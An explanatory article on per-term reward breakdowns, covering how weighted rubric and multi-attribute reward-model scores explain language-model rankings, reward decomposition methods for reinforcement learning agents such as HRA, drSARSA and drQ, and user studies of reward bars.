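# Per-term reward breakdowns as explanations of model outputs

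## What is a per-term reward breakdown, and what is it meant to explain?

A per-term reward breakdown lists the separate scores that make up the overall score of an AI system's output. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, often grade a response with a single number, which they use to train the model or to choose among candidate responses. That number frequently combines scores for several named qualities, or terms, such as correctness, clarity and brevity. Showing these scores beside the total is a common way to explain why one response scored higher than another, and it takes little extra work because the scores already exist. How much the breakdown explains depends on how the total was produced and on what the reader wants explained.

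### The policy and the scorer

Researchers call the model that produces the responses the policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a user's prompt and the action is usually a whole response.

The scorer is whatever assigns that response its number. It can be a written formula, such as a program that checks a final answer against the right one. Most requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers use a second model, either a reward model or a judge. A reward model is trained on preference data. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until the preferred response tends to get the higher score. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare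 responses. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert notes that judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of scoring accuracy, but are cheaper to set up and widely used.

A judge often works from a rubric, a list of written criteria that may carry weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts. In one version of their method, the judge marked each item as met or unmet. An "Essential" item counted for 1.0, an "Important" one 0.7 and an "Optional" one 0.3, while avoiding a listed pitfall earned 0.9. The reward was the total weight of the items the response met, divided by the total weight of all the items.

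Developers can use a response's score in several ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the policy so that its responses score higher on average, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to the model it started from. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, sampled 16 responses to each prompt, scored them all and used the scores to update the policy. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, developers generate many responses and train the model to imitate the highest-scoring ones. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy.

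### Adding up the terms

The usual way to combine terms is a weighted sum. For a prompt x and a response y, the total is

R(x, y) = Σ w_c r_c(x, y),

where c runs over the terms, r_c(x, y) is the sub-score of the response on term c, and w_c is the weight of that term. The form is older than its use with language models. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe designers who split an agent's reward into additive parts with meaningful names before learning starts, so that people can later inspect the agent's actions as trade-offs between those parts.

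A per-term breakdown keeps information that is lost when the terms are summed. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that two responses can satisfy quite different criteria and still receive the same reward. The lost information may also be what a developer needs to spot a fault. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) imagine a reward model whose high score for a response is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A developer who sees those two figures, and not just the total, can suspect a bias towards long answers and reset the weights so that length no longer counts.

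Some scores are not sums of separate terms. In a second version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10, leaving the judge to combine the criteria. This version produced better policies overall. The weighted sum was easier to interpret and gave more control, but its fixed weights were hard to tune and could be brittle. A developer may therefore prefer, for performance reasons, a score that cannot be broken down into terms.

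### A worked example

Suppose a scorer uses three terms: correctness with a weight of 0.5, clarity with 0.3 and brevity with 0.2. It grades two responses to the same prompt, A and B.

| Term | Weight | Sub-score of A | Sub-score of B | Contribution to A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.10 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.03 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.12 |
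| Total | | 0.67 | 0.72 | −0.05 |

B wins by 0.05. The last column gives each term's contribution, which is its weight times the difference between the two sub-scores. Correctness favours A by 0.10, clarity favours B slightly, and brevity favours B by 0.12. Brevity determines the winner, since A would lead by 0.07 without it. B would still win if the scorer ignored clarity.

The other columns would mislead if read alone. Correctness has the largest weight and is the largest item in B's total (0.35 of 0.72), yet it counts against B in the comparison. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond Routing Weights* about reward models that combine several scoring components and set new weights for each prompt. A component's weight shows where the model uses it but not how it distinguishes between two responses, and a wide gap in its scores may hardly matter if the weight is small.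 They therefore multiply the weight by the score gap, as in the table.

A gap of 0.05 does not yet say how strongly the scorer favours B. The standard rule for that is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers one item to another at its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score, the rule becomes

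P(B preferred to A) = σ(R(x, B) − R(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap moves it closer to 0 or 1. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

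In the example, σ(0.05) is about 0.51, so B is only barely favored. But the units of the total are arbitrary, and the probability depends on them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues multiply the total by a scaling factor before applying the rule, and start that factor at 100 in training. With a factor of 100, the same gap would give B a 99% chance. The sub-scores and weights are enough to determine which response ranks higher and which terms are responsible, but a reader also needs the scaling factor to know how strong the preference was.

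According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the rule also assumes that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that a single number determines them, that only differences in that number matter, and that comparisons are independent of one another and of the annotator. Real data often violate these assumptions, and Lambert calls the rule "a useful approximation".

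### Four meanings of "why"

A per-term breakdown directly explains only why the scorer ranked B above A. In the example, B's advantage in brevity outweighed A's advantage in correctness. Someone who asks why B was preferred may instead be asking about people, the policy or the policy's training, and those questions can have different answers.

Why a person would prefer B is a question about human judgement, and the scorer is at best a stand-in for that judgement. *Lecture 8* of the same course describes human preferences as drifting during and after labelling, varying with context and framing, and having many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. Even a scorer that predicted people's choices perfectly would not settle why they made them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general argument that a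 scientist may have a model that tracks a phenomenon perfectly, and an explanation that correctly describes the model, whether or not the model's inner structure matches that of the phenomenon. By the same reasoning, people might choose B every time for reasons unrelated to a 0.2 weight on brevity.

Actual reward models are far from perfect, and the two questions can have very different answers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for explaining reward model scores, gives an example in which the prompt asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The higher-scoring response works through numbered steps to v = 24, while the lower-scoring one just states v = 4. Both are wrong, since the solution is v = −1. When the researchers removed the step-by-step working from the first response, its score fell from about 4.8 to about 1.2, below the score of the second.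 The working helps explain why the reward model ranked the first response higher, but it would be a poor reason for a student to prefer that response.

The policy produced B through its own computation, which finished before the scorer ran. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the scores determine which response the user sees, but the policy would have written the same candidates under any scorer.

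Finally, a reader may ask why training gave the policy its tendency to write responses like B. The scorer may well be part of the answer, because rewarding brevity over many thousands of responses can make a policy terse. But the breakdown of a single comparison covers only a small part of training. It leaves out the other responses the policy generated, the penalty that kept the policy near its starting point, and any tendencies it had before a scorer graded it.

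### Faithful, plausible and predictive explanations

A breakdown can be wrong even as an explanation of the scorer. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the result. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. It argues that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because anyone able to recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation. Confusing the two matters more now that language models write fluent explanations on request. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these explanations can be coherent and persuasive but miss the computations that influenced the output.

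A weighted sum can still have this problem, even though all its parts are visible. If the scorer really does add up the terms, the breakdown is faithful about the addition, and the contributions in the table are the quantities that produced the gap of 0.05. But it doesn't explain how a neural network arrived at 0.2 for A's brevity. And if a judge lists sub-scores beside a verdict that it reached in some other way, the breakdown may be wrong even about the addition. As Jacovi and Goldberg advise, someone has to check the claim that a system is interpretable by design.

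An explanation can help people predict a system's outcomes or work better with it without reflecting how the system decided, so neither benefit shows that the explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example in which a system displays a heat map of the words that supposedly mattered to its decision. The map highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users soon learn to trust the decisions with the nicer-looking maps, and they perform better, even though the maps reflect nothing about how the system decided.

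In the worked example, "B won because it was clearer" is right about the winner and about a real difference between the responses, but clarity contributed only 0.03 and B would have won without it. Some systems describe a model's internal state in an English sentence and test the sentence by rebuilding the state from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly argue that such a sentence can carry enough information to identify the state and still be wrong about what the state does. They also repeat a caution from earlier work at OpenAI that a label can predict when some part of a network becomes active, yet may describe only something that tends to occur alongside the real cause.

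He and colleagues tested whether explanations of a reward model's scores predict its preferences, and whether they identify what influences the scores. They asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to explain why a reward model had scored one response above another. A judge then saw each stated reason and picked the response that fitted it better. For one reward model, the judge picked the higher-scoring response about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To test influence, the researchers added the stated quality to the losing response and removed it from the winning one. Both edits shifted the score in the expected direction for only about 36% of the reasons, compared with about 25% if the edits shifted scores at random. Some failures may reflect clumsy editing rather than a false reason, while any shift in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. The gap between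 prediction and influence is still large, and two other reward models gave much the same result.

Other researchers put more trust in prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures the faithfulness of a model's explanations by how much better an observer can predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs with the explanations than without them. It places this measure in an established tradition that includes LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for attributing a prediction to parts of the input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also reports a view that this kind of predictability is a special case of faithfulness.

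Much of the disagreement depends on what the observer has to predict. Naming the winner of a past comparison is a weak test, because an explanation can pass it by citing any quality that the winner happens to have more of. Predicting what the scorer would do if B were twice as long is much harder, and an explanation that kept succeeding at such predictions would have a good claim to describe what drives the score. Inferring faithfulness from that success still requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing.

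They also doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. They propose asking how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. A breakdown might describe one scorer well and another poorly, or be faithful on factual questions but not on requests for a poem.

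## How does a breakdown explain the choices of a reinforcement learning agent?

A reinforcement learning agent makes a sequence of decisions, so the immediate reward for an action is a poor guide to whether the action was good. Many agents therefore estimate a Q-value for each available action, which is the total reward they can expect if they take that action now and follow their policy afterwards. After training, they pick the action with the highest Q-value. A breakdown of Q-values is thus more directly connected to the agent's choice than a breakdown of a language model's grade is to the model's output, since a language model does not usually choose its words by comparing expected rewards.

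A Q-value alone gives little idea of why one action beats another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. The agent may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and the Q-values would look the same either way. Splitting each Q-value by type of reward would show which reason applied.

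### Splitting a forecast of reward

For a policy π, the Q-value of taking action a in state s is

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s_0, a_0) + γ R(s_1, a_1) + γ² R(s_2, a_2) + …],

where s_0 = s, a_0 = a, and the policy chooses every later action. E stands for the average over chance events. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that the reward at every step is a sum of terms, R = Σ R_c. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the Q-value splits in the same way:

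Q^π(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a).

The component Q_c^π(s, a) is the agent's expected discounted reward of type c. For example, the reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 was the sum of more than ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth.

These components resemble the weighted sub-scores of a response, but they are predictions and can be wrong. An agent may choose an action because of a large gold component and then never collect any gold. The component would correctly explain the choice but mislead anyone who took it as a forecast. The equation holds only if every component describes the same policy, and some ways of learning the components violate this condition.

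### Three ways to learn the components

After taking action a in state s, an agent receives a reward r_c of each type and arrives in a new state s′. It then moves each component a little towards the reward it has just received plus its current estimate of what will follow:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α sets the size of each update. The update also requires an assumption about the next action, a′, and the three methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues compare differ only in that assumption.

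| Method | Next action assumed in the update | What each component comes to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The best action for term c alone | Reward of type c if the agent cared about nothing else |
| drSARSA (decomposed-reward SARSA) | The action the agent really takes next, including random exploration | Reward of type c under the exploring policy used in training |
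| drQ (decomposed-reward Q-learning) | The action with the highest total over all terms | Reward of type c under the best overall policy |

Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left path leads to gold worth 10 and the right path to treasure worth 15. It can collect only one, and rewards are not discounted. HRA calculates the gold component as if the agent will turn left and the treasure component as if it will turn right, so the components predict 10 and 15. Their total is 25, though the agent can collect at most 15. drQ calculates both components for a right turn, which is better overall, so they predict 0 and 15. Under drSARSA, the predictions depend on how much the agent explores. If it picks a path at random 10% of the time, it will turn left on 5% of its visits, and the components will settle at 0.5 for gold and 14.25 for treasure.

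HRA's error in this example is a general one. Adding up the best value for each term gives at least as much as the best total that any single action can offer:

Σ_c max_a Q_c(s, a) ≥ max_a Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

The two sides are equal only when one action is best for every term. Otherwise, HRA assumes that the agent can take each term's best action at once. Each component describes a policy that pursues its own term and ignores the rest, but the agent follows none of these policies, because it acts on the sum of the components. HRA's inventors wanted to speed up learning, and it worked well in two domains. But Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training, and that even when the agent performs well, the components do not give the reward it can actually expect from each term.

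The components of drSARSA do belong to a single policy, but it differs slightly from the one people see. Developers normally switch off exploration after training, while the learned values still include the reward lost to random mistakes during exploration. Exploring less during training does not solve the problem, because explaining why an agent rejected an action requires an accurate value for that action, and the agent gets one only by trying it.

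drQ avoids both faults. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from an algorithm for teams of agents, with reward types in place of agents, and proved that it converges. The theorem says that every component Q_c(s, a) approaches the true component value of the optimal policy, with probability one. It requires the usual conditions for Q-learning: the agent must keep updating every action in every state, and the learning rates must shrink, neither too fast nor too slowly. (Their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite.)

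The total was already known to converge, but proving that the components converge required a new argument. The standard proof relies on every update shrinking the remaining error by a fixed proportion, and drQ's updates do not appear to do this early in learning. At that stage the greedy action, the one with the highest total, can still change, and each change alters the values that the components estimate. The new proof shows that the updates do shrink the error in this way after a finite number of steps.

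This guarantee covers agents that store a separate number for every combination of state, action and term. Most interesting problems have far too many states for such a table, so the researchers also built versions in which neural networks estimate the components. The theorem does not apply to those versions or to agents that are only partly trained.

### From components to reasons

To explain why an agent prefers action a_1 to action a_2, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one set of components from the other. They call the result a reward difference explanation:

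Δ_c(s, a_1, a_2) = Q_c(s, a_1) − Q_c(s, a_2).

A positive Δ_c is a reason to choose a_1, and a negative Δ_c is a reason not to. The Δ_c values are the same as the contributions in the comparison of two responses, except that they use forecasts instead of grades.

With ten or more terms the list becomes hard to take in, so the researchers also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to settle the matter. It starts from the total disadvantage of a_1:

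d = Σ |Δ_c|, over all terms where Δ_c is negative.

The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of terms whose combined advantage is greater than d. To find it, one adds the positive reasons from the largest down and stops when their sum passes d. The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why a smaller set would not have been enough. It uses the advantage that remains after dropping the weakest reason in MSX⁺:

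v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, with both taken over the terms in MSX⁺.

MSX⁻ is then the smallest set of negative reasons whose combined size is greater than v.

These definitions don't require the numbers to be forecasts, so they also apply to responses A and B. Relative to A, response B gains 0.12 from brevity and 0.03 from clarity, and loses 0.10 on correctness. The disadvantage d is therefore 0.10. The gain from brevity alone exceeds d, so MSX⁺ contains only brevity. Dropping brevity leaves v = 0, which the loss on correctness exceeds, so MSX⁻ contains only correctness.

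If B had lost 0.13 on correctness instead, brevity alone would not have been enough to outweigh the loss. MSX⁺ would contain both brevity and clarity, which together give 0.15. Leaving out clarity, the weaker of the two, would give a v of 0.12, which is less than the 0.13 lost on correctness, so B would need both.

In the original example, the short explanation leaves out clarity, which B did not need in order to win. Clarity supplies more than half of B's margin, so the explanation is a poor summary of how far ahead B was. The method also does not shorten the explanation when every reason is needed. An earlier, stricter definition by Khan, Poupart and Black assumed the worst possible value for any reason it left out, so it tended to produce longer explanations. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values the agent predicted, on the grounds that those determined its preference.

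### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

The researchers first tested the three methods in Cliffworld, a grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. Gold is worth 10, and the treasures are worth 1 and 15. An episode ends when the agent reaches a treasure, a cliff or the monster. The best route skirts the cliffs to reach the larger treasure. The grid is small enough to calculate the exact component values of any policy, which is rarely possible elsewhere. At each stage of training, the researchers calculated the true component values of the agent's current policy and measured the average gap between them and the agent's estimates.

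For the neural versions of drQ and drSARSA, the gap fell almost to zero, and both agents learned the best route. HRA's estimates stayed far from the true values, and its agent did not learn the route. In the cell directly below the treasure, it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended, although moving up would have earned 15.

The breakdown explained this odd behaviour. HRA's treasure estimates were similar to those of the other methods, but it also predicted a gold reward for each of the three actions that did not end the episode. Its gold component had learned that an agent in that cell could still go back for the gold, and its treasure component that the agent could still take the treasure later. Moving up would end the episode and forfeit the gold, so the total was higher for staying. The situation was the same at the next step, so the agent stayed again. The components explained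 the choice correctly because the agent acted on their sum, even though it never collected the gold they predicted.

The second test used Lunar Lander, in which an agent fires a rocket's engines to land it safely. The agent gains 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also loses points for using fuel and receives shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. It earns these by approaching the pad, slowing down, staying upright and touching the ground with the rocket's legs.

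The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land consistently, but their breakdowns showed that the shaping rewards determined almost all their decisions. Near the landing pad, where the researchers expected avoiding a crash to matter most, the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine consisted of speed and distance to the pad. Someone who only watched the landings would have had no reason to suspect this. This reliance matters because designers care about safe landings, and an agent may do badly wherever the shaping rewards favor actions that make a safe landing less likely.

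The agent trained with HRA learned to crash, and just before one crash it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine. The breakdown attributed this preference to the penalties for fuel, speed and instability that doing nothing would avoid. It also exposed a fault in training, because some components had large positive values although their rewards could only be negative. The researchers traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the networks. Adam could produce small positive estimates early on, which later updates amplified. This kind of error is easy to miss in a total, which can properly be positive or negative.

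The people who built the method did these case studies themselves, so the studies don't show how often other developers would find such faults with it, or whether they would find them faster. The Cliffworld measurements are stronger evidence because the researchers could check the components against exact values.

### How much a term influences a decision

Subtracting one action's components from another's works when an agent has a few actions to choose from, but a robot that sets the force in each of its joints has infinitely many. For such cases, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring a term's influence, which is how much the agent's action would change if the term were removed.

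The ideal measure would compare the best policy with the best policy for a reward that lacks the term. That would mean training a new agent for every term, so they use an approximation. It considers the agent's current action and asks in which direction, and how strongly, the Q-value would push that action to change. The influence of term i is the difference that removing the term makes to this push:

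I_i(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s, a)‖.

Here Q_¬i is the total without term i, and λ is a step size. The gradient ∇_a gives the change in action that would raise the value fastest, and how steep the rise is. Because the total is a weighted sum, the expression reduces to λ |w_i| ‖∇_a Q_i(s, a)‖. A term therefore has a strong influence if its predicted reward changes steeply with the action. A term whose predicted reward is large whatever the agent does has almost no influence, just as a high sub-score that two responses share doesn't contribute to the difference between their totals. The measure describes a term's influence only at the current action, so it doesn't show how the agent would act after learning without that term.

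To compare terms, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each term's influence by the total for all terms. They applied the measure to a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward through an obstacle course and loses it for falling. On one run, forward movement had more influence than falling except when the robot was in danger of dropping into a pit and when it later met an obstacle it could not pass. It stood still at that obstacle for the rest of the run.

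They also tracked influence during training on Lunar Lander and averaged it over ten runs. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout. This agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues saw, although the two groups used different learning algorithms and measures.

The robot also tested whether acting on a breakdown helps. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent predicted almost no forward progress. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was keeping the robot from trying to walk, so they started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1. The robot then made significantly more progress early in training than one with a constant weight. This improvement is better evidence for their diagnosis than a plausible explanation alone, but they chose these examples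 to illustrate the method and did not count the cases in which it did not help.

Learning a value for each reward term is harder than learning one total, and it can make the agent perform worse. The soft actor-critic algorithm uses two networks to estimate each Q-value and takes the lower estimate to counter over-optimism. The first decomposed version took the lower estimate separately for each term, and it performed clearly worse than the original across eight environments. Taking all the components from whichever network gave the lower total worked better. With this change and a method for reconciling conflicting updates, the decomposed agent matched the original overall.

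MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the components are the agent's estimates and may be wrong. These estimates also hold only for the current policy. Changing the weights in the sum shows how that policy would score under different priorities, but an agent trained on the new weights might behave quite differently.

### Splitting reward by time

An action's expected reward can also be split by when it will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. Split by time step, the two forecasts are:

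- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes give 4 points before discounting. The drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner. A breakdown by type would show treasure for one route and coins for the other, but not that the drone chose based on timing.

Temporal reward decomposition trains a network to predict the reward at each of the next N steps, plus a single value for all later rewards. These parts add up to the ordinary Q-value, for the same reason that the components of a reward do. For long tasks, each output can cover several steps. Existing agents for three Atari video games played about as well after being retrained to make these predictions. In Breakout, for example, a retrained agent scored 399, compared with 387 for the original.

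Comparing two actions can then show whether a choice affects the amount of reward or only its timing. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing at once with doing nothing for a step. Firing brought an earlier reward and waiting a later one, but the forecasts then converged, so the choice made no lasting difference. The researchers did not test whether such plots help people understand an agent better.

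The two kinds of split can in principle be combined to forecast each term at each step. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain reinforcement learning agents, supports both kinds. A language model reads the reward function's code, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the function to return them separately. The developer doesn't have to separate the terms by hand, but the explanation then depends on the language model dividing and naming them sensibly.

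### Do people understand an agent better with a breakdown?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested breakdowns on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent's tank had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. One group saw only the game. A second also saw a bar chart splitting each action's Q-value into six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A third saw the game with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game state that most affect the agent's estimates. The fourth saw the game with both the chart and the maps.

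At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four basic facts about the agent. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the groups were pooled, people who saw reward bars scored higher than people who did not (p = 0.012). The advantage from saliency maps was weaker and not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

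The bars also helped some people notice a flaw. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy, although it attacked friendly units only when it had no alternative. Eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. The cause was the training algorithm, drSARSA. The agent had sometimes attacked friendly units at random while exploring, and its estimates still accounted for such attacks after exploration had stopped.

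Predicting the agent's next move was harder. Participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation of that move, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier explanations. No group improved over the session, and the value of the explanations varied from one decision to the next. Reward bars seemed to help in three situations with an enemy tank, which the agent ignored unless it was the only enemy left. The bars made it easier to see that forts were worth more. At another decision, everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong. At three more, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. These patterns are best treated as tentative, because they come from single decisions in one small game and the researchers looked for explanations of them afterwards.

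Explanations also took effort to use. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) is a longer account of the same experiment. In it, people who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps. The group that saw both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

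*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found a clearer benefit on a different task. After screening, the study had 127 online participants for a driving simulation and 159 for Pac-Man. Each participant studied several agents with different priorities, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane, and judged which of two rewards each agent valued more. Depending on the condition, participants saw either a random sample of the agent's play or moments when its choice made a large difference. Half the conditions included reward bars.

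Reward bars significantly improved people's judgements in both environments, whichever scenes they saw. Showing important scenes instead of random ones helped only in Pac-Man, and only without the bars. For one driving agent, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw random scenes judged correctly 44% of the time with the bars and 18% without them. But the bars did not make people much more confident or satisfied, which is a reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them.

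The size of the benefit partly reflects the task, because participants had to rank the agent's priorities and the bars nearly displayed that ranking. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. For Pac-Man, they had worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars also displayed. The bars were also not the only difference in the comparison, since people with bars saw still images and people without them saw short videos.

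Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, and the agents chose actions by adding up the components shown in the bars. In that sense, the bars reflected the agents' true decision-making, as Septon and colleagues say. But each component estimated what the agent could earn by pursuing one reward alone, so a bar could include rewards that the agent would never collect. In Pac-Man, participants also saw bars only for the action the agent chose. A tall bar for eating pills might then mean that the agent made the move because of the pills, or that it expected plenty of pills whichever way it went.

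Together, the two experiments give fair evidence that people can read an agent's general priorities from reward bars, but much weaker evidence that people can use the bars to predict its next move.

### Which features of the state produced the values?

Even an accurate breakdown leaves out what the agent was responding to. It may show that an agent moved left because it expected a reward for catching a gopher, without showing whether that expectation depended on the gopher, a hole in the ground or something irrelevant on the screen. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limits the practical value of sub-rewards as explanations.

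Saliency maps for each component, like those in the Oregon State experiment, are one possible remedy. But when Lu and colleagues made such maps for the Atari game Gopher, the map for the component that predicted rewards for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. The displayed score changes as a result of those rewards and does not cause them. The map might have accurately shown what the network used, but it would be a bad guide to why filling a hole earned points.

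Their alternative trains the system to identify which parts of the state matter for each sub-reward. For every sub-reward, it learns a mask that hides all but a few features of the state. Training favours masks whose visible features are sufficient to predict the sub-reward, are as few as possible, and overlap as little as possible with those for other sub-rewards. Lu and colleagues also alter aspects of the image that should make no difference, such as the displayed score, and train the system to keep its internal description of the state the same.

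The method has two versions, R-Mask and Q-Mask. R-Mask learns masks that predict the immediate sub-rewards. Q-Mask also makes the agent learn each component of its Q-value from the masked state alone, which ties the explanation more closely to the decision. R-Mask gave clearer masks and higher scores in the Atari games, but Q-Mask was better at identifying the true causes in a small grid game where these were known.

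To check R-Mask, Lu and colleagues compared the action the agent chose from the full state with the one it chose from the masked state. The two matched 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, so in about a third of that game's decisions the mask hid something that affected the choice. Agreement there rose to 88% when the researchers dropped the requirements for few features and little overlap, but the masks then hid very little. The reward terms in Ms. Pac-Man are hard to separate because eating a power pill earns points and also lets the agent eat ghosts for more. Lu and colleagues list such interdependent rewards among the limitations of their method.

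## Where do the sub-scores of a language model's response come from?

The sub-scores of a language model's response usually come from a separate scorer, unlike the components of a Q-value. Developers produce them in two main ways. They can train a reward model with one output for each attribute, such as helpfulness or verbosity, to predict the ratings a response would receive, or they can have a judge assess the response against each written criterion in a rubric. With either method, the weighted sub-scores add up exactly to the total if the scorer calculates the total as their sum, but some scorers calculate it differently.

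### A reward model with one output per attribute

A recorded preference shows which response an annotator chose, but not why or how strongly they preferred it. Some datasets contain ratings of each response on several attributes, and developers often convert these into preferences before training. Wang and colleagues point out that this treats a pair rated 1 and 5 the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. In 2024 they built ArmoRM, a reward model that learns directly from the ratings.

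ArmoRM takes a prompt and a response as input. A language model, Llama-3 8B, reads both and represents them internally as a long list of numbers, f(x, y). A final layer converts these numbers into 19 outputs, each of them a different weighted sum of the same list. Training adjusts the layer to make the squared difference between the outputs and the recorded ratings as small as possible. The ratings came from eight datasets:

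| Dataset | Examples | Outputs trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | A single score |
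| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | A judge's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Shares UltraFeedback's output for instruction following |

Wang and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes separate because different raters had followed different instructions. For example, 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. ArmoRM therefore has two outputs for helpfulness. At least two other outputs are overall ratings, so a breakdown can list "overall quality" among the reasons for a high overall score.

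No response used to train ArmoRM had ratings for all 19 of the model's outputs, and training ignored the missing ratings. The outputs for code were therefore trained only on answers to coding requests, although ArmoRM also calculates them for a poem or a medical answer.

To combine the outputs, a second, smaller network takes the prompt as input and assigns each output a weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The aim was to make safety count for a lot on prompts that invite a harmful answer and for little on requests for help with mathematics. The weights depend only on the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt share them, and one can calculate each term's contribution as in the worked example.

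Most of the outputs turned out to rise with verbosity, and weights that cannot be negative cannot cancel this out. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each of the others:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbosity.

They chose each λ_i so that the corrected output had no rank correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. If g_i is the weight that the second network gives to output i, the total is

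R = Σ g_i r_i′ = Σ g_i r_i − (Σ g_i λ_i) r_verbosity.

The last part shows how verbosity can get a negative weight. The correction works on average over one dataset, so length may still influence the score on other kinds of prompts.

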